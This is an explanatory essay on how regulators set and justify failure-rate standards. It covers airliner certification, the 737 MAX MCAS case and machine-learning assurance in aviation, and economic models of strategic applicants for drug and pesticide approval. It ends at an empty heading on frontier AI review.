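An airline cannot carry passengers in a new model of aircraft until a regulator issues a type certificate, which approves the design. In the US, the regulator is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), and in the EU it is the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). The manufacturer must show, through analysis, ground tests and flight tests, that the design meets every applicable regulation. To change a certified model, the manufacturer can apply for an amended certificate, and the regulator then concentrates on reviewing the changes.

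The most important regulation for rare failures is 14 CFR 25.1309, which covers an airliner's equipment and systems, including software. The FAA revised it in August 2024 through a rule titled *System Safety Assessments* (2024). An accompanying FAA circular, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), describes one acceptable way to comply and ties the allowed probability of a failure to the harm the failure would do.

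| Severity | Typical effect | Allowed probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience to passengers | No limit |
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Significantly more work for the crew, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Crew can't be relied on to cope, or a few people are seriously hurt or killed | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion |

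Each step up in severity divides the allowed probability by 100. If regulators cared only about average harm, the table would imply that a catastrophic failure is 100 times as bad as a hazardous one and 10,000 times as bad as a major one. Few regulations separate the probability of a failure from its severity this clearly.

The limits are approximate. The FAA may accept a calculated rate of three in a billion for a catastrophic failure, because data on component failures are seldom precise enough to support a finer distinction.

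### Where one in a billion comes from

British regulators derived the number in the 1960s and 1970s, beginning with their work on the supersonic airliner Concorde. According to the FAA, they reasoned as follows:

1. Severe accidents happened about once in a million flight hours.
2. Roughly 10% of them resulted from the design of aircraft systems, which gives one in 10 million hours.
3. An aircraft has no more than about 100 different system failures that could destroy it. Sharing the one in 10 million equally among them gives each a limit of one in a billion.

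The regulators had found it impractical to add up the probabilities of every hazard on an aircraft, so they assumed there were 100 and gave each the same allowance. An aircraft with 300 such hazards, all exactly at the limit, could still pass with three times the intended accident rate.

The limit was based on the accident record of the time, so it in effect requires that new systems not make flying more dangerous than it was then. Flying has since become much safer, but the FAA has kept the numbers. It says they are not targets for the accident rate, and it defends them because, in its view, aircraft designed this way have proved acceptably safe in service.

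A limit of one in a billion is less extreme than it sounds. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, calculate that a failure at this rate has about a 10% chance of happening at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. If each aircraft had 100 possible failures of this kind, all at the limit, the fleet would average ten catastrophic failures over the same period. Modern airliners have fewer than that, so most of their possible failures probably have rates well below the limit.

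### What flight tests can show

If a failure occurs at a constant average rate of *r* per hour, the chance of seeing none in *T* hours is *e*^(−*rT*). To be 95% confident that the true rate is below *r*, testers need that chance to fall to 5%, which takes about 3/*r* hours without a failure. For a rate of one in a billion per hour, that is about three billion hours.

| Failure-free hours | How long this takes | Highest rate consistent with the result, at 95% confidence |
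|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | One aircraft for a year | 1 in 1,000 |
| 3 million | 1,000 aircraft for a year | 1 in a million |
| 3 billion | 1,000 aircraft for 1,000 years | 1 in a billion |

A test programme for a new airliner lasts a few thousand hours, which is too short by a factor of about a million to measure a failure rate as low as the limit. If a design had a catastrophic fault that struck once in 10 million hours, 100 times the limit, a 3,000-hour programme would have a 0.03% chance of exposing it. Because this sensitivity is so low, a clean result would barely change the odds that the design has such a fault. Flight tests are still valuable for finding frequent faults and checking how the aircraft handles.

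The broader allowance of one catastrophic failure per 10 million flight hours, for all systems together, can be checked by observation. This would take 30 million flight hours, or ten years for a fleet of 1,000 aircraft, and the aircraft would be carrying passengers throughout.

### Why software is harder

Engineers can measure how quickly a given kind of pump wears out. Software, which doesn't wear out, fails when it receives a combination of inputs that its designers handled wrongly, and the fault has been there from the start.

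In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA engineers Butler and Finelli considered a system that may fail only once in a billion ten-hour flights. Running one copy until it failed would take more than a million years on average. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would come after an average of 114 years.

They then considered whether programmers could test a program, fix each bug they found and project the trend. In one program from an earlier experiment, 98% of inputs still caused a failure after the first fix, but only 0.08% did after the sixth. On the fitted trend, each fix cut the failure rate to about a quarter of its previous level. If that continued, the program would be reliable enough after 23 fixes, but the 23rd bug would cause failures so rarely that finding it would take about 340,000 years. For the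 six programs in the experiment, the projected time to find the last bug ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

Littlewood and Strigini found the same diminishing returns in a military-style command and control system. After 40 failures and 6,380 units of running time, the estimated average time to the next failure was 289 units. After 130 failures and 74,364 units, it was 1,054. Nearly twelve times as much testing had made the program less than four times as reliable. Programmers find the frequent bugs first, so later bugs take longer to find and fixing them improves reliability less. A fix can also introduce a new fault, and the only way to rule that out by testing is to start counting failure-free hours again.

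Another proposal is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the output that at least two of them agree on. If each version fails once in a million runs, the program runs every second, and the versions fail independently, the system fails about once in 100 million hours. Butler and Finelli show that without independence, the failure rate could be anywhere from zero to about one in 100 hours. John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found that versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder to handle than others, so an input that makes one version fail is more likely to make another fail. Showing that versions almost never fail together would take as much testing as showing that a single program almost never fails.

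Littlewood and Strigini also ask what someone with no prior opinion should conclude from a period of failure-free operation. They calculate the chance that a program survives another *t* hours, after *T* hours without a failure, as *T* / (*T* + *t*). A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing therefore has an even chance of lasting another 1,000 and about one chance in 1,000 of lasting another million. Someone who wants even odds of a million failure-free hours after testing for only 1,000 must have believed in nearly those odds before the test, because the test adds almost nothing to their confidence.

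Computers have become much faster since then. Ten thousand simulators, each running 100 times faster than real time, could complete three billion simulated flight hours in about four months. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accept that simulation has extended what testing can show, but point out that other doubts then matter more, such as whether the test equipment is trustworthy and can detect a wrong answer. A billion simulated hours would not reveal a hazard that nobody had put into the simulator. They also say their argument does not set one numerical limit on the reliability that can be claimed for all software, since a program of a few lines can support stronger claims than an air traffic control network.

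### What certifiers use instead

Certifiers rely mostly on other evidence: analysis of possible faults, redundancy, control over how engineers develop the system, and the service history of similar equipment.

Fault analysis begins with a functional hazard assessment, in which engineers list what could go wrong with each function and classify each failure by severity. They then work out what would happen if each part failed. They also draw a fault tree showing which combinations of failures could lead to a disaster, and use measured failure rates for the parts to calculate the disaster's probability.

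Redundancy can make total failure very unlikely. If a hydraulic system fails once in 100,000 hours and an independent backup fails equally often, the chance that both fail in the same hour is one in 10 billion. But if 1% of failures disable both systems, perhaps because a burst tyre cuts both pipes, the chance rises to one in 10 million, which is 100 times the limit. Certifiers therefore look for shared causes of failure, such as fire, leaking fluid, a common power supply or the same maintenance mistake on both sides.

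A backup that has already failed unnoticed is just as dangerous. The FAA wants manufacturers to eliminate such hidden faults where practical. Where they can't, one acceptable approach is to check the part often enough that its failure rate multiplied by the time between checks is no more than one in 1,000. A part that fails once in 100,000 hours would then need a check at least every 100 hours.

The FAA also requires designs in which no single failure can cause a catastrophe, however improbable the manufacturer calculates that failure to be. It allows narrow exceptions, such as a failure so physically implausible that any experienced engineer would dismiss it, but the manufacturer may not use a probability calculation to argue for that one. The rule is a sensible precaution against bad estimates. If engineers think a part fails once in a billion hours and it really fails once in a million,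 a design that depends on that part alone is a thousand times more dangerous than they believe. If the design has a backup for the part, that failure alone still won't cause a catastrophe.

These calculations don't work for software, so certifiers examine how it was developed. The main standard, DO-178C, was written by an industry body and is recognised by the FAA. It has five levels, based on how much harm a malfunction could do. Developers have to meet 71 objectives at the strictest level, compared with 26 at the lowest level that has any. At the strictest level, they must trace every requirement to the code that implements it and all code back to a requirement, and their tests must show that each condition in a decision can affect its outcome independently.

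That process does not measure a failure rate. An earlier version explained that the available methods of estimating software errors could not be trusted to the degree required. Littlewood and Strigini objected that regulators demanded a very low failure rate and then, because nobody could prove it, accepted a different kind of evidence that was not sufficient. Other industries have faced the same difficulty. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508, an industrial safety standard, highly recommends statistical testing for its most critical software but acknowledges that the technique can hardly demonstrate extreme reliability.

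A good process would be stronger evidence if it had a long record of producing safe software. If we start with no opinion about the process and it succeeds in all *n* attempts, the estimated chance that the next attempt succeeds is (*n* + 1) / (*n* + 2). After ten successes, the estimated chance that the next product fails is still about 8%. Even those ten successes would be hard to confirm, because nobody can tell whether a program meets a one-in-a-billion limit until a large fleet has used it for decades.

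In their 2011 article, Littlewood and Strigini suggest a better way to interpret evidence about the development process. Careful development is evidence that a program contains no dangerous fault at all, and they call the probability of this its "probability of perfection". It provides little evidence about how often a faulty program would fail. Suppose a dangerous fault would cause a failure once in 100,000 hours. To bring the average rate down to one in a billion hours, the chance that the program contains such a fault must be no more than one in 10,000. In this example, the limit per flight hour therefore assumes a base rate of faulty software designs, much like the base rate of drugs that fail. The assumed rate is very optimistic compared with that for drugs, since about half of all drugs entering Phase III miss approval.

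The accident record gives some support to the optimism. Investigators have traced few, if any, fatal airliner crashes to code that failed to meet its written requirements. Wrong requirements have been a bigger problem.

Finally, certifiers accept similarity to an older system as evidence, as the FDA does with medical devices, but they require more than the FDA's 510(k) route, which lets a device maker rely on a predicate device that nobody ever showed to be safe. For a major failure, a good service record on a similar system is usually enough if the manufacturer explains the differences. For a hazardous or catastrophic failure of a complex system, the manufacturer must show that the two systems are closely similar in both design and use. It must also show that the older system complies, which normally requires access to all of that system's design data.

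### The Boeing 737 MAX

The FAA certified the first 737 in 1967 and approved the 737 MAX in March 2017 as an amendment to the original certificate. One MAX crashed off Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing all 346 people on board the two aircraft.

The MAX had larger engines than its predecessor, and in some conditions they tended to push the nose up. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to counteract this. A sensor on each side of the fuselage measured the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If one sensor's reading was too high while the pilots were flying manually with the flaps up, MCAS tilted the horizontal tail to push the nose down. Pilots could reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the high reading persisted, MCAS pushed the nose down again five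 seconds later.

**How Boeing classed the hazard.** After the second crash, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reviewed Boeing's safety analysis. Its *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) reports that Boeing had classed an unintended activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major". That class allowed the activation to occur up to once in 100,000 hours and to result from a single failure. Had Boeing classed it as catastrophic, the limit would have been 10,000 times lower, and a design that could act on one faulty sensor would have been unacceptable however rarely the sensor failed. The FAA's review of the aircraft's return to service (2021) listed the reliance on a single sensor first among the safety issues and the repeated commands second.

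**What Boeing assumed about pilots.** The "major" rating depended on pilots noticing the problem quickly, trimming the nose back up and, if the movement continued, following the procedure for a runaway stabiliser, which includes switching off the electric trim. Boeing used these assumptions for all its models, and they were consistent with FAA guidance. It tested them in a simulator by making the stabiliser move as MCAS would. But the tests didn't simulate the sensor fault that would trigger MCAS, so the test pilots didn't face the fault's other effects. On the real flights, these included a shaking control column, which warned of a stall, and alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed.

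Boeing had evidence against its assumption. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, describes a 2012 simulator session in which a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an MCAS activation and found the result "catastrophic". FAA guidance allowed for a response in four seconds. Boeing noted the episode in at least six internal documents but could find no record of telling the FAA. It also did not tell airline pilots about MCAS, reasoning that they did not need the extra information.

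The effect of the assumption is easy to calculate. The crash rate is the rate of false activations multiplied by the share of crews who fail to recover. If false activations happen as often as the "major" class allows:

| Share of crews who fail to recover | Crashes | Multiple of the catastrophic limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a billion hours | 1 |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million hours | 100 |
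| 2 in 3 | 1 in 150,000 hours | About 6,700 |

The actual share was two-thirds, though from only three flights. The day before the Indonesian crash, a different crew had the same fault on the same aircraft, switched off the electric trim and landed safely. In Ethiopia, the evidence suggests that the pilots also switched off the electric trim, but the aircraft was already badly out of trim. They seem to have switched it back on half a minute before impact, and MCAS activated again.

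US law lets the FAA authorise a manufacturer's own employees to approve parts of a design. By the end of the 737 MAX project, Boeing employees had this authority over most of the certification plans, including the approval of MCAS. Delegation means the FAA doesn't need to match Boeing's engineering staff, and employees may know the product better than any outsider. But they are paid by a company that wants the aircraft approved. During development, Boeing changed MCAS to operate at lower speeds. An international panel of regulators concluded in 2019 that the FAA knew too little about the system to assess it independently.

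After the first MAX crash, the FAA issued an emergency directive reminding pilots of the runaway stabiliser procedure. In December 2018 its analysts estimated that, without a fix to MCAS, a fleet of about 4,800 aircraft would have about 15 more fatal crashes over its life. If each aircraft flies 75,000 hours, that is about one crash in 24 million hours, or roughly 40 times the limit for catastrophic failures. The FAA let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on new software.

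That decision is easier to understand over a few months than over the fleet's lifetime. About 350 aircraft would fly around 440,000 hours in five months, and at the predicted rate the chance of another crash in that time was about 2%. But the fleet had flown perhaps half a million hours when the first aircraft crashed, and at that rate the chance of another crash within five months was better than even. One crash is poor evidence of a rate, but the FAA's lower figure still relied on crews to recover, the assumption that had just failed, because it took for granted that nearly all of them would do so now that they had been warned.

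### A wrong rate or a wrong model

An analyst can underestimate the danger of an aircraft by getting a failure rate wrong. For example, a sensor might break ten times as often as its manufacturer reported. Better data would correct that mistake without changing the rest of the analysis. An analyst can also have the right rates but misunderstand what happens after a failure, and more data on sensors would not correct that.

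The MAX looks like a case of a wrong model, in which the error was the belief that pilots would cope when MCAS misfired. The fleet had flown roughly a million hours when regulators grounded it in March 2019, and in that time two faulty sensor readings had triggered MCAS and led to crashes. Going by these two events, MCAS misfired about once per 500,000 hours, well within the limit of once per 100,000 hours for the "major" class.

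Boeing and the FAA had treated the pilots as the backup. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure reports that, after the first crash, a Boeing official told American Airlines pilots that MCAS was not a single point of failure because the trained pilot was part of the system. A backup has to be independent of the failure it guards against. Pilots do rescue aircraft from many faults, which makes the official's argument a reasonable one in engineering terms, but here the faulty sensor also set off the alarms that distracted the crew.

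A simulator test that reproduced the whole failure might have caught the error, as might a reviewer independent enough to ask for one. Stricter numerical limits would not have caught it, because lowering the limit for major failures from one in 100,000 to one in a million would still have left MCAS in the wrong severity category. Changing the default would not have helped either, because the MAX was already banned from passenger service until Boeing proved its case.

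In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about systems that can move the controls without a command from the pilot. The FAA must approve the individual employees who act on its behalf, and the law bars managers from putting undue pressure on them. The FAA must also review a manufacturer's assumptions about human behaviour before delegating work on new safety-critical features. These changes mostly address how the system is modelled and who checks the model, and they do not change the numerical limits.

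The FAA revised its circular partly in response to the law, which called for clearer documentation of failures and of the time pilots need to respond. A manufacturer that relies on the crew should now verify that pilots will recognise the warning and can act in time. If they might not, it should consider what happens next and whether to change the design. However, the FAA still regards the probability of crew error as impossible to calculate. If the warning is recognisable and the workload isn't excessive, the manufacturer may assume that the pilots will respond successfully, which sets the share of crews who fail to recover at zero in the calculation above. The new checks make a manufacturer less likely to assume this wrongly, but it can still treat a failure that most crews would handle as one that every crew will.

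### Machine learning in aircraft

Machine learning weakens all four substitutes for testing. A neural network might find the runway in a camera image and guide an aircraft towards it. Its behaviour comes from millions of numerical weights set during training, so engineers cannot list its parts and ask what happens when each one fails. A backup network trained on similar images may miss the same runway in the same fog. The code that runs the network is short and simple, and a developer could meet the DO-178C objectives for it without learning whether the weights are any good. Such networks also have little service history.

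Even a million test landings would not show that the network is safe enough. If the landings were independent and realistic, and the network handled them all without a dangerous error, the true error rate could still be as high as three in a million landings, at 95% confidence. With one landing every two flight hours, that is about 1,500 times the limit for a catastrophic failure.

EASA has gone furthest in writing down an alternative, which it calls learning assurance. Its 2024 guidance extends process control from the code to the data. Developers must define the conditions in which the network will operate and show that the training data represent them. They must also keep the test data separate, estimate how well the network will perform on new inputs, and check that the version installed on the aircraft behaves like the trained one. The guidance covers systems that assist people or work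 alongside them. It defers more autonomous systems and excludes networks that keep learning in service. In November 2025 EASA proposed to begin turning this approach into formal rules.

The FAA's 2024 roadmap also distinguishes a system that has finished learning from one that continues to learn. Certifiers can examine a fixed network once, but a network that keeps changing may stop resembling the version they approved. The FAA wants to work within existing rules as far as possible and to start with uses where a failure would do little harm, then apply the experience to riskier ones.

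Starting there makes statistical sense because the limit for a major failure is one in 100,000 hours, which 300,000 failure-free hours are enough to support. A hundred aircraft could log those hours in a year while the network ran in the background without controlling the flight. In such roles, regulators can measure a failure rate instead of assuming one. The experience will transfer less well to riskier uses, because a network that predicts engine maintenance and one that finds runways may have little in common. Littlewood and Strigini pointed out in 1993 that nobody had a convincing measure of how similar two programs are, and similarity is even harder to measure between trained networks.

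Safety also depends on putting the network in the right severity class. A network that finds the runway and only advises the pilots may be classed as low risk because they can look out of the window and overrule it, but they may stop looking after a thousand correct landings.

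## What the four regimes share, and how their rules change the failure rate

In all four regimes, the maker usually has to supply evidence before it can sell a new product, and it runs most of the tests itself. The regimes differ in what they count as a failure, how often they expect one and how much evidence they demand.

| | Drugs | Medical devices | Pesticides | Aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
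| What counts as failure | No effect, or risks that outweigh the benefits | Serious harm or no effect, usually measured by recalls | Unacceptable harm to people or wildlife | A system failure that would destroy an airliner |
| Unit | Candidate entering trials | Device on the market | Substance, or one use of it | Flight hour |
| Assumed rate | High for early candidates, lower for late-stage ones | Low for devices that resemble older ones, higher for new designs | High enough to refuse untested substances, but well below 90% | At most 1 in a billion for each kind of failure |
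| Observed rate | 93% of candidates entering Phase I and 49% entering Phase III never win approval | Class I recalls of 0.8% of 510(k) devices and 5.2% of those with premarket approval | 22% of old EU substances that got a full decision | Too low to measure for most faults, but two crashes in about a million hours from one fault on the 737 MAX |
| Default | Off the market | Off the market, with exemptions for many low-risk devices | Off the market | No passenger flights |
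| Evidence demanded | One or two pivotal trials | Comparison with an older device, or a trial for the riskiest | Animal and environmental studies | Fault analysis, backups, controlled development and flight tests |
| Watched after release | Side effects, but rarely lack of effect | Recalls and problem reports | Periodic reviews and promised studies | Accidents and faults in service |

The assumptions about drugs and devices broadly match the record. Most early drug candidates fail, and the devices that get the strictest review have more serious recalls than other devices.

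Approval rules match failure rates worst where a regime treats different products the same way. The FDA lets companies use the 510(k) route even when the predicate, the earlier device used for comparison, had a class I recall. Drug trials for pancreatic cancer and prostate cancer customarily use the same 2.5% significance threshold. The 737 MAX failed for a different reason, a wrong assumption about how pilots would respond.

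Other differences come from how serious an error would be. Aircraft limits are extremely strict because one failure can kill hundreds of people. The US food standard for pesticides and the EU's ban on hazardous substances both give little weight to the loss of a useful product.

All the observed rates describe products whose makers knew the rules. A company that expects to fail a review may never apply, so a change in the rules can change the failure rate.

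### When a worthless product is worth testing

Tetenov (2014), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing and Private Information*, treats approval as a game between a regulator and a company that knows how good its product is. The regulator first announces how strong a trial result must be. The company then decides whether to pay for a trial. If the result is strong enough, the company wins approval and makes a profit, even if the product is worthless and the result was luck. A company with a worthless product will therefore run the trial only if:

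chance of a false approval × profit from approval > cost of the trial

Suppose the trial costs $50 million and approval brings a profit of $1 billion before that cost. The company would break even on average if the chance of a false approval were 5%. At 4%, it would average $40 million before the trial cost and so lose $10 million. At 6%, it would come out $10 million ahead.

Such a small difference can greatly change the pool of applicants. Suppose companies hold 100 drugs that work and 1,000 that don't, and a working drug has an 80% chance of passing.

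| Chance that a worthless drug passes | Worthless drugs entering trials | Failure rate among drugs entering trials | Worthless drugs approved | Share of approved drugs that are worthless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0% |
| 6% | 1,000 | 91% | 60 | 43% |

If all the worthless drugs had entered under both rules, the looser rule would have raised false approvals only from 40 to 60. Most of the actual increase comes from worthless drugs whose makers apply only under the looser rule.

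Tetenov's threshold is the trial's cost divided by the profit from approval. It includes neither a failure rate nor the harm done by a false approval. A strict rule can therefore be meant to make it unprofitable for companies to run trials of products they know don't work, as well as to guard against frequent or severe failures. This makes it even harder to infer an assumed failure rate from a rule.

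The threshold suits a regulator who does not know what share of potential products is worthless. If companies applied regardless of the rule, the regulator could guarantee that approvals did no harm only by refusing everything. In Tetenov's model, companies with worthless products don't apply, so the regulator has that guarantee even with an imperfect test. A regulator who expects some good products should be a little more lenient, because the benefit of approving more good products outweighs the harm of approving a few bad ones. As the expected share of bad products approaches 100%, the best threshold approaches cost divided by profit.

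The relevant failure rate is the share of bad products among all those companies *could* submit. Tetenov argues that good ideas are scarce and bad ones almost unlimited, so this share may be very high. It is also hard to observe, because the companies that a rule deters are "completely hidden from the regulator".

### How profitable would a placebo be?

A later version, *An economic theory of statistical testing* (Tetenov, 2016), puts the threshold at about 15% for an average Phase III trial. The customary 2.5% would be needlessly strict if every drug were average, but at 15% companies could still gain by bluffing with a very profitable drug.

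*Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2022) calculates what a company could expect to gain by putting a placebo through Phase III. It assumes a total cost of $50 million, which is low for Phase III, because a company that knew its drug didn't work would choose small, cheap trials. The third row below applies the same calculation to a single trial at the usual threshold.

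| Rule | Chance that a placebo is approved | Gain if approval brings $1 billion | If it brings $10 billion | If it brings $100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success in both of two trials | 0.0625% | −$49 million | −$44 million | $13 million |
| Success in one trial at a stricter threshold | 0.5% | −$45 million | $0 | $450 million |
| Success in one trial at 2.5% | 2.5% | −$25 million | $200 million | $2.45 billion |
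| Success in either of two trials | 4.94% | −$1 million | $444 million | $4.9 billion |

The two-trial rule deters bluffing with all but the most profitable drugs. The loosest rule doesn't deter it with a $10 billion drug and barely deters it with a $1 billion one. Bates and colleagues say this rule is looser than the FDA's usual practice, but they note that the agency approved aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug, after one successful trial and one unsuccessful one. The FDA's new single-trial default is stricter than the third row suggests, because the agency also asks for confirmatory evidence.

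Bates and colleagues use these results to criticise the thresholds of up to about 30% that Montazerhodjat, Lo and Isakov recommend for some diseases. Those recommendations assume that the share of drugs that work is fixed, but a looser threshold could lower that share.

### Applicants that know more than the regulator

Companies are seldom certain that a product is worthless. In Carpenter and Ting (2007), *Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas*, the company knows more about its product's quality than the regulator does, but neither knows it exactly. The company can run an experiment, apply for approval or give up. Experiments cost money, and both sides see the results.

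The regulator in this model can deter companies with the worst products but not those with products just below its standard. A slightly substandard product may do well in an experiment by luck and then look much like a good one. As a result, the average approved product is often only just good enough.

A higher cost of applying also makes the regulator more confident in those who still apply. The regulator then approves more of them, and false approvals per application can rise. Relying too much on deterrence can therefore undo part of the benefit of deterrence.

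Carpenter and Ting also compiled records of 16,723 drugs that had reached human testing. Companies had submitted only 2,789 of them, or 16.7%, to the FDA. They had abandoned the others or left their development unresolved, so the FDA had made no approval decision on those drugs.

### Who controls the testing

In *Research and the Approval Process*, Henry and Ottaviani (2019) compare three ways of dividing control between a company that pays for research and an evaluator who decides whether to accept the product. They match each one to a period in US drug regulation.

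**The company decides when to stop its research.** In the early twentieth century, companies chose how much evidence to gather, and doctors and patients decided whether to use the drug. In the model, the company stops as soon as it has just enough evidence for the evaluator to accept the product. Suppose half of 100 products are sound, research is free, and a false approval is ten times as bad as a false rejection. The evaluator will accept any product with at least a 91% chance of being sound. The company can then get all 50 sound products accepted along with five of the failures, and the harm from those five exactly cancels the benefit of the 50.

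**The evaluator can ask for more.** After 1938, the FDA could require further evidence if a company's first submission did not satisfy it. In the model, this raises the standard for approval, but companies also abandon doubtful products sooner because success costs more.

**The evaluator commits to a standard in advance.** Henry and Ottaviani associate this arrangement with the 1962 law. The evaluator does best by announcing a standard somewhat lower than the one it would insist on case by case. Companies are more willing to keep testing when the target is easier, and both they and the evaluator gain from the commitment.

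If research were free and instant, commitment would eliminate both kinds of error. When research is expensive, companies give up on too many sound products under all three arrangements, but the problem is smallest when they control the process themselves. Henry and Ottaviani conclude that company control is better for society once research is costly enough. They count the company's profit as a benefit to society and assume that the company cannot hide bad results. A regulator who doubts either point has less reason to give up control.

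### Rules designed for strategic applicants

Bates and colleagues propose a scheme for a regulator who doesn't know the share of worthless products or the size of the market. Before the trial, the company chooses how much profit it may earn for each possible result. The regulator accepts any choice under which a worthless product would earn, on average, no more than the trial costs.

For a $50 million trial, the company could choose a $1 billion limit on its earnings with a test that a worthless product has a 5% chance of passing, or a $10 billion limit with a 0.5% chance. Either way, a worthless product would earn at most $50 million on average, so a company could not expect to profit from testing a product it knew was worthless. A company with strong faith in a valuable drug would choose the harder test for the larger reward. Bates and colleagues prove that, if the mix of applicants is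 unknown, the schemes with the best worst-case outcome are exactly those in which a worthless product's average earnings do not exceed the cost of the trial.

*Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation* (Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas, 2026) extends the idea to evidence that arrives in stages. It uses a score that starts at 1. If the product is worthless, the score has at most a 1-in-20 chance of ever reaching 20 and a 1-in-100 chance of ever reaching 100. A regulator could let the company earn $500 million when the score reaches 20 and another $2.5 billion when it reaches 100. A company with a worthless product would then earn at most $25 million on average from each payment, so its average total wouldn't exceed the $50 million cost. This holds even if the company stops the trial at the most favourable moment.

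The FDA does not cap profits, so it could not adopt either scheme unchanged. A regulator might approximate one by limiting how widely a company may sell a product and relaxing the limit as evidence accumulates.

A rule can also deter companies from testing good products. In *Strategic Hypothesis Testing*, Hossain, Chen and Chen (2025) count a good product that never enters testing as an error, just like one the regulator rejects. They warn that strict thresholds can keep out drugs with low revenue, such as those for rare diseases. If a drug certainly works and has an 80% chance of passing a $50 million trial, the trial is worthwhile only if the profit exceeds $62.5 million. If the company has to run two such trials at once and pass both, the profit must exceed $156 million.

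### What a failure rate can't justify

A low failure rate among applicants may result from a strict rule, so it is not by itself a reason to loosen the rule. In the example with 1,100 drugs, an official who sees no failures at the 4% threshold might conclude that companies bring only good drugs to trial. If the official then raises the threshold to 6%, ten of every eleven applicants will be worthless.

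The FDA's move to a single trial carries a milder version of this risk. Prasad and Makary defend the move by saying that the drugs now reaching pivotal trials are promising, but companies chose many of those drugs when approval might have required two successful trials. Suppose each trial costs $50 million, approval brings $1 billion, and a company is unsure whether its drug works.

| Trials required | Lowest chance of working that makes testing worthwhile | Chance that such a drug works if it passes |
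|---|---|---|
| Two, run at once | 16% | 99.5% |
| One | 3% | 52% |

Most applicants would be more promising than these borderline cases, and companies have limited money to spend on products that are unlikely to succeed. The FDA had also accepted single trials for years before it changed the default, so the pool of applicants may already have adjusted. Still, the success rate under the old rule probably overstates the rate under the new one.

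The decision to pay for a trial is evidence, since it shows the company thinks its chances are above the minimum. *Incentive-Theoretic Bayesian Inference for Collaborative Science* (2023) describes how a regulator can design a test around that decision to learn about the company's private estimate instead of assuming a failure rate.

You also can't apply a failure rate measured under one regime directly to another, even after converting the units. Bates and colleagues give an example in which the test and the potential products stay the same but the revenue from approval changes. A trial costs $10 million, and a worthless drug has a 5% chance of passing it. If approval brings $100 million, companies with worthless drugs don't apply, and every approved drug works. If approval brings $1 billion, those companies all apply, and with 20 worthless drugs for every working one, 56% of approved drugs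 are worthless.

Anyone who borrows a failure rate for a new field, such as AI, therefore needs to compare the cost of testing, the profit from approval and how much companies know beforehand. Cheaper tests deter bluffing less, so if the $50 million trial cost only $5 million, the threshold that deters it would fall from 5% to 0.5%.

### What happened when rules changed

The EU's review of old pesticides shows how strongly companies select what they submit. About two-thirds of the substances dropped out without a full decision, so the 22% failure rate applies only to those that companies thought worth defending. In the models, safe products with small markets would drop out too, so the review does not show that requiring dossiers mainly removed substances that would have failed.

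The 2016 reform of US chemicals law led EPA to restrict a larger share of new chemicals, even though the chemicals themselves had not changed. An analyst who used the earlier share to predict the number of restrictions under the new law would have badly underestimated it.

Drug success rates fell in the decade to 2023, while approvals based on a single trial became common. The looser rule may have drawn in weaker candidates, but a shift towards cancer and other difficult diseases could also explain the pattern. Drugs that companies choose because of the 2026 policy will take years to pass through trials, so its effect on the pool of candidates is not yet visible.

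Carpenter and Ting tested their model on a 1992 law under which companies pay the FDA fees to fund faster reviews. They treated the law as a cut in the total cost of applying, since the earlier sales that faster reviews allowed were worth far more than the fee. The model predicted fewer false approvals, because the regulator should trust applicants less when applying is cheap. Among drugs that large companies had developed relatively quickly, those submitted after the law were 13 percentage points less likely to be withdrawn in another developed country. The other groups showed no clear change. Other changes at the FDA during the same years could also explain the result.

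These cases are good evidence that companies respond to rules and that measured failure rates depend on those rules. They are much weaker evidence of how many worthless products companies would submit under a looser rule.

### Where the models fall short

In the simplest models, companies know more about their products than they do in reality. Tetenov shows that the threshold can still work when companies are unsure, provided that profit does not rise too steeply with quality. If it does, a small chance of a large profit can make a trial worthwhile for the company even though the regulator should expect a net harm. In one of his examples, the product has a 90% chance of being harmful and a 10% chance of being a great success. Bates and colleagues accept that companies rarely know a drug is useless, but note that companies have a nearly endless supply of abandoned candidates to try.

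The models also leave out penalties that make bluffing less attractive than it appears in the placebo table. Bates and colleagues mention lawsuits, damage to a company's reputation and insurers who refuse to pay much for a drug with marginal evidence. Carpenter notes that most of the mathematical models ignore repeated dealings between a company and its regulator. A drug company that expects to submit more products has good reason not to risk losing the FDA's trust by submitting a placebo.

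Even a regulator who accepts the models would struggle to set the threshold. Bates and colleagues cite estimates of Phase III costs ranging from a median of $20 million to a mean of $291 million. If profits are between $1 billion and $10 billion, the threshold could be from 0.2% to 29%.

The models also fit some products better than others. Bluffing about effectiveness is more profitable with drugs than with pesticides, because farmers soon notice when a pesticide doesn't work. Deterrence works only on companies that suspect their product is bad. A company that wrongly believes its design is safe will pay for any test it expects to pass, so the cost of certification gives little protection against a mistake like Boeing's assumption about how pilots would respond on the 737 MAX.

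## Frontier AI: review before release, as practised and proposed

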